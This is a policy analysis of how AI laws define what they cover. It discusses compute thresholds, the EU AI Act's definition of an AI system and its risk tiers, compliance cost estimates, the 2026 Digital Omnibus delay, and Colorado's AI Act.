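A legislature should find out whether a harmful product moved into the excluded class or was there from the beginning, because the two cases need different responses. If the product moved to avoid the rule, the boundary runs between close substitutes, and a small change may fix the problem, such as taxing both kinds of loose tobacco at the same rate. If the product was always outside, either the legislature misjudged where the harm was or the product's use has changed. The legislature then needs evidence about the whole excluded class, including the harmless products an extension would cover.

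A useful first test is whether the excluded products existed before the law. ChatGPT was on sale years before New York's 2025 law on AI companions, so general assistants were already outside the law's definition when it took effect and cannot have been driven out by it. The state's newer law filled a gap that had been there from the start. Companies can also influence where the boundary goes, as Google seems to have done by supporting chatbot bills that exempt embedded features. A company that obtains such an exemption gets the benefit of regulatory arbitrage without changing its product.

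A second test is whether products cluster just inside the excluded class. Suppose that before a compute threshold took effect, developers trained ten models a year just below it and ten just above. If they then trained 16 below and four above, about six models had probably moved below the threshold. Goodhart noted that activity clusters just below size limits in finance. But with so few frontier models, a shift of six could be chance, and better training methods would also let developers use less compute regardless of the law.

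Arbitrage between countries is a separate matter. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) describes an international competition over the rules in which governments and AI companies act strategically, and governments must weigh the risk of arbitrage against that of fragmented regulation. If a developer leaves a country to avoid its law, extending the law to more classes at home will not bring the developer back and may encourage others to follow. The effects of a move abroad can also depend on who bears the harm. British regulators were relieved when foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a large London office project, because British banks would not suffer the losses. A country gets no such protection when an AI developer moves abroad but still serves the same users over the internet.

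*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) divides the ways a company might avoid the EU's AI Act into three tiers. The company might stay outside the law's scope, fit within an exemption, or place its product or its own role in a category with lighter duties. Even a law that covers AI across sectors therefore has several boundaries, and extending it would require a different change at each. Legislators would address the first kind of avoidance by widening a definition and the second by narrowing an exemption, while regulators might be able to address the third by moving a use to a stricter category.

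Yew and colleagues found little documentation so far of companies avoiding the act in these ways, and drew on older cases from other fields. Part of the reason is that some of the strictest AI rules, such as the EU's duties for high-risk uses and New York's broader chatbot law, have not taken effect yet. The frontier laws mostly require developers to publish plans and report incidents, which may cost too little to justify redesigning a model. Outsiders might also be unable to see how a company responds. In Laufer and colleagues' model of an AI supply chain, no product changes class, but a weak rule on one company leads its supplier to do less safety work.

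So the AI evidence does not support an estimate of *m*. The tobacco and mortgage results suggest that *m* will be high where a company can change class cheaply and customers barely notice the change. Those conditions probably fit a chatbot whose class depends on its marketing better than a frontier model, which is expensive to train and loses value if it is less capable than its rivals.

### Boundaries that companies can cross safely

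Goodhart's remedy was to put the boundary where crossing it makes a business less dangerous. Regulators would identify the institutions whose failure would seriously disrupt an important market, publish the criteria, and let each institution choose between regulation and becoming smaller. Most hedge funds would choose to stay small. He welcomed this because he wanted them small enough to fail without harming everyone else. Such a rule makes *k* smaller than *h* in the formula, so each business that moves adds to the harm averted. In the earlier example, if the 300 products that moved did only 0.2 units of harm each, the narrow rule would avert 590 units, compared with 500 when nothing moves.

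Goodhart acknowledged that the remedy has a gap, because many small institutions can behave like one large one if they all make the same investments and sell at the same time. He also did not think governments could separate regulated banks from unregulated businesses by forbidding the banks to run or lend to them, since foreign banks could supply the money and hedge funds could set up a central institution of their own. He preferred rules that impose heavy costs only when they are most needed, or that give businesses something valuable in return, as deposit insurance does for banks.

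A compute threshold for frontier models passes Goodhart's test only while compute predicts how dangerous a model is. If a developer trains a smaller model to stay below 10^26 operations, and that model cannot help anyone build a weapon, the law has made the public safer without regulating the developer. But if better methods make the smaller model as capable as a larger one, *k* equals *h*, and the developer has escaped the rule without reducing the risk.

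## Whether AI classes can be defined in a way that lasts

A compute threshold can stop reflecting how dangerous a system is even if no developer tries to avoid it. Developers replace their models every few months, while a statute may stay in force for decades. A legislature that plans to extend a rule later may first have to fix the original definition.

### Six tests of a legal definition

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019, later revised) draws six tests for legal definitions from European and American law. A definition should be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive. It should be precise enough to give a clear answer in each case, and understandable to people without expert knowledge. It should be practicable, so that a company or court can apply it easily, using information it already has. It should also be flexible enough to still apply as technology advances.

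Some of these tests have legal force. EU legislation may not go further than its aims require, which counts against over-inclusive definitions. American courts can strike down a law so vague that people "must necessarily guess at its meaning". Practicability and flexibility are only good drafting practice, so an outdated definition can still be valid law.

Schuett argued that lawmakers should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to decide what a law covers. Many definitions compare machines with human intelligence, but researchers have not agreed on how to define that either. Others refer to achieving goals, which would cover a program that plays games but might exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognize pedestrians, because it fails to achieve its goals. The only requirement for a legal definition that the term clearly meets is flexibility. Some definitions of AI are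 decades old and still usable, probably because they are too general to become outdated.

He recommended that lawmakers instead name the technique, use or capability that causes the risk they want to reduce. The table gives his ratings, which he acknowledged were subjective.

| Test | The term "AI" | Technique | Use | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
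| Not under-inclusive | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Precise | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Flexible | Passes | Unknown | Debatable | Passes |

Every kind of definition leaves out some systems that need regulation. Schuett suggested combining them. For example, a rule could cover facial recognition systems that are used by police and trained on labeled examples, a method called supervised learning. But each added condition can exclude dangerous systems as well as harmless ones. A police system trained on unlabeled images might fall outside this rule even if it made the same mistakes. A law that covered any system meeting at least one of the conditions would miss fewer dangerous systems but include many more harmless ones.

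### Switches, ladders and matrices

Definitions also differ in how many classes they create. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier classifications of AI systems and identifies three models. A switch gives a yes-or-no answer about whether a system is covered. One engineering standard, for example, covers systems that have some autonomy and adapt to their context. A switch is easy to remember and apply, but AI systems vary along a continuous range, so a single cutoff will usually cover too many of them or too few.

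A ladder sorts systems by risk, usually by combining the likelihood of harm with its severity. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed five levels, from no special measures to a ban. Mökander and colleagues considered ladders highly stable because the levels do not refer to any particular technology. However, someone has to estimate the risk first, and managers who want a project to go ahead have a reason to estimate low.

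A matrix classifies systems on several dimensions. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published one that uses a system's context, data, model and task. This approach gives regulators the most detail, but just ten features with two possible values each produce 1,024 combinations. New technology can also add features or change the possible values. Mökander and colleagues concluded that lawmakers have to trade off how well a classification fits its purpose, how simple it is and how long it lasts.

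Under the EU's AI Act, the definition of an AI system determines whether the act applies at all, and the risk tiers determine which duties follow. Defining AI systems too broadly can therefore do less harm than defining them too narrowly. A spam filter counts as an AI system but falls into the lowest tier, so including it adds little burden for its maker. The act imposes no duties for a system that the definition wrongly leaves out, however dangerous its use.

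A ladder whose levels depend on intended use is also less stable than it looks. The AI Act's first draft, for example, had a gap for general-purpose models. Mökander and colleagues wrote mainly about how organizations govern their own AI, and they noted that courts need more precise classifications than companies do.

### The EU's definition of an AI system

Under the AI Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after release, and "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements, but most do little to narrow the class. All software runs on machines, for example, and the word "may" makes adaptation optional. The definition therefore depends mainly on inference,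 which separates AI from software that only follows rules written by people.

The guidelines count both machine learning and reasoning from knowledge written down by experts, as in early medical diagnosis programs, as inference. Hogan Lovells' *What is an AI system?* lists four groups outside the definition: tools for mathematical optimization, basic data processing such as spreadsheet formulas, classical heuristics, and simple prediction systems.

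The boundary between these groups is hard to follow. The guidelines include search methods among the techniques that make a system AI, yet the Commission's example of an excluded heuristic is a chess program that searches through possible moves. In Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), lawyers found no obvious logic behind the examples in the February 2025 draft.

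Whether logistic regression counts as AI has more serious consequences. This statistical method, much older than modern AI, estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several factors. A welfare office could use it to estimate how likely a claim is to be fraudulent. The guidelines list it among the mathematical optimization methods they exclude. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that the exclusion applies only when the method is used for optimization, and that the same method is AI when it helps decide who receives a benefit. If ICCL is wrong, a welfare office could avoid the act's high-risk duties by using an older method to make the same decision.

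ICCL, an Irish civil liberties group, also objected to a passage in the draft that treated long use of a method as a sign that it was not AI. Under a test based on age, methods would drop out of the covered class as they got older, without anyone amending the law.

The Commission finished the guidelines in July 2025, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. The Commission also warned against applying the definition "mechanically", which makes it more flexible but harder for a company to apply with confidence.

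Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, argue that the definition establishes what regulators have authority over but does little to help them decide what to do. An octopus can change its color and shape but always has three hearts and eight limbs. Tomić and Štimac would likewise focus on the parts of AI systems that do not change: the decision model, the data and the interface. Rules organized around these parts might well last. But most software has data and an interface, so the framework is more useful for examining a system than for deciding whether the rules should cover it.

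### Placing real systems on the EU's ladder

Even when a product is clearly AI, its maker may not know which risk tier applies. appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) applied drafts of the act to 106 business systems. It classified 19 as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly banned, but could not place the other 42, or 40 percent. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent, compared with the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15 percent. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, developed the classification method with several partner companies.

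appliedAI classified nine of the ten systems for human resources as clearly high-risk, but the classification of seven of the ten for accounting and finance was unclear. Few of the doubts concerned AI techniques. appliedAI did not know whether national or European definitions of critical infrastructure applied, or whether a company legally required to look for money laundering was acting "on behalf of" a public authority. It was also unsure whether a system counted as a "safety component" if a backup would prevent an accident when the system failed.

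The study probably overstates how unclear the law was. appliedAI worked from public descriptions and acknowledges in its *Risk Classification Database* that missing details contributed to some of the unclear results. appliedAI was also asking negotiators to change the draft. It heard in discussions with EU institutions that most of the unclear cases could fall into the lower tier.

Still, the results cast doubt on Schuett's view that definitions based on use are easy to apply. *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023) found that only the computer scientists recognized some high-risk cases, while only the legal specialist recognized others. A small company may not employ either kind of expert.

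The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) repeated the exercise under the final act, using a language model and human reviewers to classify 628 German AI startups by their riskiest product. It classified 142 as high-risk and could not place 69 (11 percent), so between 23 and 34 percent of the startups were high-risk, a much narrower range than in 2023. The range may be narrower because the final text is clearer than the drafts, but the difference could also come from the two studies' different samples and methods.

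The institute also found that the same software can change tiers. Software that predicts maintenance needs may be low-risk for factory machines but high-risk for wind turbines. Software that plans work shifts may be low-risk if it uses the expected number of customers but high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. This flexibility helps the law cover new uses without an amendment, but companies must recheck their classification whenever the use changes. The institute wanted clearer guidance on the "intended purpose" of modular products and systems made of several agents.

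In May 2026, almost two years after the act entered into force, the Commission published draft guidelines with examples of high-risk systems, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026).

### Training compute

Compute thresholds avoid most of this uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of weights the model uses to process each token (a piece of text) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A developer chooses both before training begins. With a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens, training takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the developer knows in advance that the model will cross the American threshold. Developers generally cannot measure a model's capabilities until they have trained it, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*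 points out.

As the industry grows, however, a fixed threshold covers more models. When California legislators were debating SB 1047 in 2024, the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so models above 10^26 would have been unfamiliar. The forecast that Crowell & Moring reported implies that the number of models above 10^26 will nearly double each year from 2027, passing 200 by 2030. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 would cover at least as many. By then, many of these models may be ordinary products far behind the frontier.

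Better training methods also let dangerous models fall below the same threshold. Some developers use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each piece of text through only part of the model. If the trillion-weight model used a tenth of its weights at a time, training it would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold but above the EU's. The model might be somewhat less capable as a result.

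Another example in Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* is Google DeepMind's Griffin, which performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. With one-sixth of the tokens, the original trillion-weight model would need about 2 × 10^25 operations. If both savings applied in full, it would need 2 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds. Distillation has a similar effect, because the smaller model does not repeat all the computation that went into the larger one. *Beyond FLOPs* warns that thresholds may also push developers toward methods that use less compute, whether or not the resulting models are safer.

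These savings compound. If the compute needed for an ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2029. By then, even the EU's threshold would not cover new models with that ability.

Developers and users can also improve a model's results without adding to its training compute, by letting it do more computation when people use it. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem, and software can check the answer, 30 independent attempts raise the chance of at least one correct solution to 96 percent. The method works less well when attempts repeat the same mistake or nobody can tell which answer is right.

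*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that computation at the time of use, together with tools and memory, has broken the link between training compute and capability at the frontier. In its example, an ability needs 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 when the model can reason longer or try repeatedly. These figures are illustrative, so they do not show how far the link has weakened in current models. But neither the EU's threshold nor the one in Biden's revoked order counts computation at the time of use.

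A definition based on a numerical threshold may stop being useful even if the threshold is updated. In the 1990s, American export controls defined supercomputers by how many operations they could theoretically perform each second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the government had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. A law based on training compute could fail in the same way if capability came to depend mostly on what happens after training.

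### Definitions based on the "most advanced" models

A law can avoid a fixed numerical threshold by comparing models with one another. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that this creates a "moving target problem". A model can drop out of the class when a better one appears, even though its risks and uses have not changed.

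If this year's best model gives an unskilled attacker a 10 percent chance of disabling a hospital's computers, and a model released next year gives a 40 percent chance, the older model will no longer be among the most advanced, but it will still give an attacker a 10 percent chance. The total danger from it may rise if its price falls and more people use it. The definition has a different problem when progress slows, because many models perform about equally well and nobody can say how many count as the most advanced.

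The EU's fixed presumption at 10^25 operations gives some protection against this, since an older model that crossed the threshold keeps the presumption when a better one appears. But a developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, which the act defines as specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues find it most convincing to read this definition as covering only risks that are significantly greater in the most advanced models. It would then exclude a serious risk that older models pose to the same degree, such as fake nude images, which models well behind the frontier can produce. EU lawmakers eventually dealt with that harm by banning the use.

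Some writers want models to leave the class over time, as they would under Maldonado's proposal to keep redefining the frontier. *Legal Considerations* describes an "epistemic" definition, which covers models whose abilities and risks regulators do not yet understand. Dropping a model once regulators understand it makes sense if the law is meant to discover what new models can do, but it makes less sense if the law requires safeguards, because a model can still be dangerous after regulators understand it. Regulators can also mistake familiarity for knowledge, as happened with existing chemicals under American law.

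An early version of SB 1047 covered models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. A model would not leave the class when its rivals improved, because the comparison year was fixed, and a more efficient model could enter the class with less compute. But regulators would have needed reliable ways to compare models from different years, and researchers find it hard to design good tests of general models. After industry objections, legislators replaced this part of the definition with a requirement that a model cost more than $100 million to train.

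### Functional definitions

A functional definition classifies systems by what they do, regardless of their size or rank. Schuett considered such definitions flexible, but they can cover unexpected systems. His definition of physical interaction, for example, covers any system that senses its surroundings and uses machinery to change them, which includes vending machines as well as industrial robots.

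More dramatic abilities are no easier to define. Schuett suggested that a law on very advanced AI might cover "recursive self-improvement", which he defined as an agent's ability to repeatedly improve its own performance. Read literally, this definition would cover not only a system that redesigns itself to become generally more intelligent, but also AlphaGo, which got better at the board game Go by playing against itself millions of times. Definitions of companion chatbots that also cover homework tutors are too broad in the same way.

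Lawmakers can narrow a functional definition by adding a test of consequences. EU data protection law, for example, restricts certain automated decisions that have legal or "similarly significant" effects on a person. This test covers software that rejects a loan application, but not an assistant that reminds someone of a friend's birthday. However, someone has to judge which effects are significant, and people may disagree about borderline cases. The Texas bill's "material impact" test would have required a similar judgment.

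Regulators also have to decide what to test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that a frontier system's capabilities depend on its context, its instructions, the tools it can use and its interactions with other systems. A model might fail a test of hacking ability on its own but pass it when connected to software that runs its code and reports any errors.

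### One agent under four definitions

A hypothetical company trains a model with eight billion weights on two trillion tokens of computer code. This takes about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American threshold and a hundredth of the EU's. The model is very good at finding security flaws in software but at little else. The company builds it into an agent that can run programs, remember the results and try again thousands of times. It sells the agent to hospitals for testing their own networks, but a criminal could use the same agent to attack those networks.

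| Kind of definition | Is it covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU definition of an AI system | Yes | It uses machine learning to generate outputs; its duties depend on its use |
| Training compute | No | Its training compute is far below both thresholds |
| Most advanced general-purpose models | Probably not | It is too specialized, however well it does its one task |
| Function: can find and exploit software flaws without human direction | Yes | The complete agent can do this, though the model alone might not |

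If the purpose is to prevent cyberattacks, the functional definition is the only one that covers the agent because of the danger it poses. The EU definition covers the agent for the same reason it covers a spam filter. A functional definition would also cover legitimate security tools, so the law would have to impose duties that the makers of those tools could reasonably meet.

Lawmakers could instead set a lower compute threshold for models trained on code. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI prohibits certain transactions involving such models above 10^24 operations, compared with 10^25 for other models. These thresholds can cover small models in fields that lawmakers already know are dangerous, but they don't measure what the agent gains from its tools and repeated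 attempts.

### The defense of imperfect thresholds

Defenders of existing definitions reply that every legal boundary misclassifies some cases and that courts interpret vague terms all the time. Schuett accepted this but thought "AI" was vaguer than most legal terms. He also pointed out that judges will have to solve the same problem if lawmakers leave the definition to them.

Numerical thresholds have a stronger defense, which several of their critics partly accept. Hacker and colleagues think a legislature may reasonably limit duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute to spare small companies, give developers a clear rule, or concentrate enforcement where risk is most likely. They object when a law implies that models below the threshold cannot pose systemic risk. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also want clear lines, because a test with many qualitative parts would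 leave developers uncertain. When the AI company Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" but acknowledged that the threshold might miss some powerful models.

The comparison with other laws weakens over time. A minimum driving age can last for decades because sixteen-year-olds in one decade drive much like those in the next. But a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 may have little in common with one trained with the same amount in 2024. So the law's long experience with imperfect thresholds is a good reason to accept a compute threshold at the start, but a weaker reason to expect it to keep working.

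Ansari considers compute thresholds useful as a first screen, and some of the researchers he cites would add capability tests and monitoring after release. A first screen can save regulators money, though its value can decline. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and a thorough test costs $1 million. Testing every model would cost $1 billion. If a threshold selects 30 models, including eight of the dangerous ones, regulators can find those eight for $30 million.

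Suppose that several years later developers again release 1,000 models, ten of them dangerous, but 200 models exceed the same threshold and only four of these are dangerous. Testing the 200 costs $200 million and misses six of the ten dangerous models. Finding each dangerous model now costs $50 million, up from less than $4 million. An agent like the one sold to hospitals would go untested in both years, because its model needs too little training to exceed the threshold.

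## What wide coverage has cost and how far it has been enforced

If any fixed definition misses a growing number of dangerous systems as the technology changes, a legislature might prefer to cover every system and sort them later. That works only if companies can afford the duties and governments can put them into force. The main test is the EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so all estimates of their cost are forecasts.

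### Estimates of the cost per system

Many of the forecasts go back to *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) wrote for the European Commission while it drafted the law. They took an AI product that cost €170,000 to develop, listed the tasks that each planned requirement would create, and estimated how long each task would take. They estimated that human oversight would cost €7,764 and robustness and accuracy €10,733. With the requirements for training data, record-keeping and information, the total was €29,277, or about 17 percent of the development cost.

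A company would pay that much only if it did none of this work already. Most developers test their products for accuracy whether or not a law requires it. Renda and colleagues expected existing practice and growing experience to reduce the cost by about 36 percent by 2025, to roughly €18,700. They left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants because these vary too much from company to company.

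The most expensive item is a quality management system, the written procedures a company follows to design, test and monitor its products. Renda and colleagues estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A company can spread most of this over all its products. At the top of the range, a company with one high-risk product would pay about €431,000 in the first year, including the €29,277, while a company with ten that all shared one system would pay about €69,000 for each. Small companies therefore bear the heaviest burden, as they did with audits of financial controls in the United States.

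The European Commission's own figures were much lower. Its *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives a one-off cost of €6,000 to €7,000 per application and a recurring cost of €5,000 to €8,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. Khari Johnson's WIRED article *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left out the cost of setting up a quality management system because most companies making AI already had one. Haataja and Bryson also pointed out in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* that the Commission omitted some costs counted in its supporting study. The Commission's internal reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, gave a version of the assessment a negative opinion.

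Critics of the law used the higher figures. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the press release for a Center for Data Innovation report, put the cost for a small or medium-sized company at up to €400,000. In March 2026, Bonefeld-Dahl's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* gave an initial cost of €320,000 to €600,000 for a company with 50 workers. She heads DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association that was lobbying for changes to the act.

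| Source | Estimate | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | €6,000–7,000 once; €5,000–8,000 recurring; €3,000–7,500 to verify | One application, without setting up a quality management system |
| Renda and colleagues | €29,277 | Five requirements for one product, if the company does none of the work already |
| Renda and colleagues, quoted by the appliedAI Institute | €216,000–319,000 in the first year | One product at a company with 50 employees, including setup |
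| Mueller | Up to €400,000 | One high-risk system at a small or medium-sized company, including a new quality management system |
| Bonefeld-Dahl | €320,000–600,000, then up to €150,000 a year | A company with 50 workers |

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from assuming different kinds of company. A medical device maker that already has a quality management system would be closer to the top of the table, and a startup selling its first hiring program closer to the bottom. Bonefeld-Dahl's range probably overstates the startup's cost. She attributes her lower figure to the 2021 study, but it matches the top of the study's range for a company of that size. Her upper figure matches the sum of three costs from a German industry association, including €300,000 in annual operating costs, so it is not purely an initial cost.

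### From €31 billion to €2 billion

Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the Commission's study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had misused the study's numbers. CEPS said he had probably applied the 17 percent figure to all AI spending, including spending on systems with no high-risk duties, and had assumed that no company already did any of the work the act would require.

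If only 10 percent of spending goes to high-risk systems, as Renda and colleagues assumed, the cost falls from €31 billion to €3.1 billion. If existing practice and experience also cut the cost by 36 percent, it falls to about €2 billion.

Mueller told WIRED that the debate depended on how many systems would count as high-risk, and later surveys have given his view some support. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to fall in that category under the draft law. Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), which covered 113 European startups, put the share at 33 to 50 percent. About 16 percent of the startups said they were considering giving up AI or moving out of the EU. They were stating intentions in response to a draft, and they had an interest in changing it.

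The appliedAI Institute found that 25 percent of the startups it could classify under the final law were high-risk, and concluded that the Commission's estimate did not apply to German startups. But the institute counted companies, while the Commission counted applications. The 628 startups had 2,451 uses of AI, or about four each. If each use had an independent 7 percent chance of being high-risk, about 25 percent of companies with four uses would have at least one high-risk use. The chances are not independent, because a company that sells one hiring tool is likely to sell another, so the share of high-risk uses is probably between 7 and 25 percent. Even at 25 percent, the corrected version of Mueller's total would be about €5 billion.

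These totals leave out the harm the duties would prevent and the products that companies decide not to build. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose production kept shutting down at night because animals set off its safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, then abandoned the project after looking at the act's requirements. The example comes from a lobbyist, and nobody knows how common such cases are.

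### Missing technical standards

The AI Act states its requirements in general terms, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and relies on technical standards for specific tests. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply. Without such a standard, the company has to work out for itself what a regulator will accept.

The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards in May 2023, seven months before negotiators agreed on the law. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management systems, in October 2026. The others were still in development.

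*Making digital regulation work*, a March 2025 article on the OECD's AI website, counted about 35 planned standards and estimated that a company would need six to 12 months to adopt one. It called for fewer standards and a delay of at least a year. Renda and colleagues had warned in 2021 that too few organizations were qualified to certify AI products, and that those organizations could not estimate their prices until they knew what to test.

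The new dates may not leave enough time either. If a company needs a year to adopt a standard, any standard published after December 2, 2026, will come too late for the December 2027 deadline. If it needs six months, the cutoff is June 2027.

### The 2026 delay

The EU's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on June 16 and the Council gave its approval on June 29, though some accounts date the law's adoption to May 29. The law took effect on July 27, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply.

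| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Most transparency duties; fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| December 2026 | The ban on sexual deepfakes |
| December 2027 (was August 2026) | High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit |
| August 2028 (was August 2027) | High-risk AI in products such as medical devices |

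A law meant to cover all AI has therefore come into force one class at a time. General-purpose models, which the Commission's first draft in effect left out, became subject to binding duties 28 months before hiring software will. This order is close to what supporters of frontier-first regulation wanted, but the later classes already have a date on which their duties will apply unless legislators pass a law to prevent it. Legislators have now done so once, postponing the duties much as the SEC kept postponing audits for small companies.

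The 16-month delay also exempts more hiring and credit software from the new requirements. If a company has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling that system afterwards without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Because a significant change ends the exemption, products should lose it sooner than American medical devices lost theirs. But the same condition could give a company a reason not to improve an old system when it should.

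The act no longer covers machinery directly, and matching requirements must apply under the machinery rules by August 2028. Bonefeld-Dahl had asked for the same treatment for medical devices and radio equipment, but they did not get it. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide which duties it can limit for those products.

The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", one of the terms that had made business systems hard to classify. Software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer counts, unless its failure could endanger people or property. All small and medium-sized companies may now use a simpler quality management system, which the act had allowed only for the very smallest. This change should reduce the largest item in the cost estimates.

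### Two readings of the delay

Critics see the delay as evidence that the law covers too much. Patrick Glauner, a German professor of AI, told French and German legislators in 2021 that the draft's definition would cover almost all software, even a program that calculates an average. In *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2022), he argued that laws on medicine, aviation and other dangerous activities already covered most of the risk, so a law for all sectors would duplicate requirements and cause disputes over who was responsible. The final definition is narrower than the one he criticized, but later events give more support to his point about duplication, since the omnibus moved machinery out partly to avoid overlapping rules.

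Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the omnibus should have gone further. She considers the duties for high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

Defenders cite the same fact approvingly. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the core requirements remain and that the omnibus did not postpone the existing bans or the duties for general-purpose models. The appliedAI Institute did not expect the changes to have much effect on how many startups are high-risk. The omnibus gives late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the changes, and does not suggest that the list of high-risk uses was too long.

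The defenders' best evidence is the rules for general-purpose models. Those rules also lacked harmonised standards, which the Commission had not requested by October 2026, but they applied on time because developers could use a code of practice written for them. If the EU had finished standards for high-risk systems in 2025, the main official reason for delaying the rules for those systems would have disappeared.

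The comparison also helps the critics, because a code for a small number of model developers is easier to write than standards that have to work for exam scoring, credit and surgical robots. Breadth was probably one reason the standards were late. It caused more direct trouble for the act's rule on AI literacy, one of the few duties that applied to all systems regardless of risk. The rule required every company that provided or used AI to ensure that its staff understood it well enough. The omnibus weakened this to a duty to support staff training, on the grounds that the stricter version did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones.

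Lobbying played a part too. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a November 2026 article, the public policy professor Philip Haynes writes that large technology companies pressed for simpler rules and more time, while German Chancellor Friedrich Merz argued that regulation was holding back industrial AI. Some civil society groups saw the omnibus as a retreat from rights they had fought for. Missing standards gave supporters of the law a reason to accept a delay that its opponents already wanted. Machinery and medical devices both lacked standards, but only machinery left the act's direct scope. The act's particular overlap with machinery law, or the influence of the companies affected, explains that difference better than the missing standards do.

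Cost seems to have been a smaller concern at first. Renda and colleagues reviewed 408 position papers sent to the Commission before it wrote the draft. At least 74 said the Commission's definition of "high-risk" was unclear or needed improvement, and at least 46 mentioned compliance costs. Companies may have complained more about cost once they could see the actual duties.

No regulator can enforce the high-risk duties yet, so the EU's experience does not yet show whether regulators can find companies that put themselves in the wrong tier. To help regulators find them, the omnibus kept the rule that a company must record its reasons and enter its product in a public database if it decides the product is exempt even though its use is on the high-risk list. New York City's hiring law has no such register.

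### Colorado and Canada

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was narrower than the EU's but broad for an American state law. It covered AI that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on how, and in August 2025 they postponed the start date to June 30, 2026. In 2026 they replaced the act with a narrower statute.

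Federal pressure cannot fully explain why Colorado postponed and later replaced its law. President Trump's executive order criticizing the law and telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court came in December 2025, four months after the postponement. Congress had considered blocking state AI laws earlier that year, but the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1. The talks in August failed largely over how to divide liability between developers and their customers. A law on hiring software alone would have raised the same problem, but the Colorado law's wide coverage probably made it harder to solve, because banks, hospitals, schools and landlords all had a stake. By 2026 legislators faced both the old disagreement and the federal threat, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the replacement.

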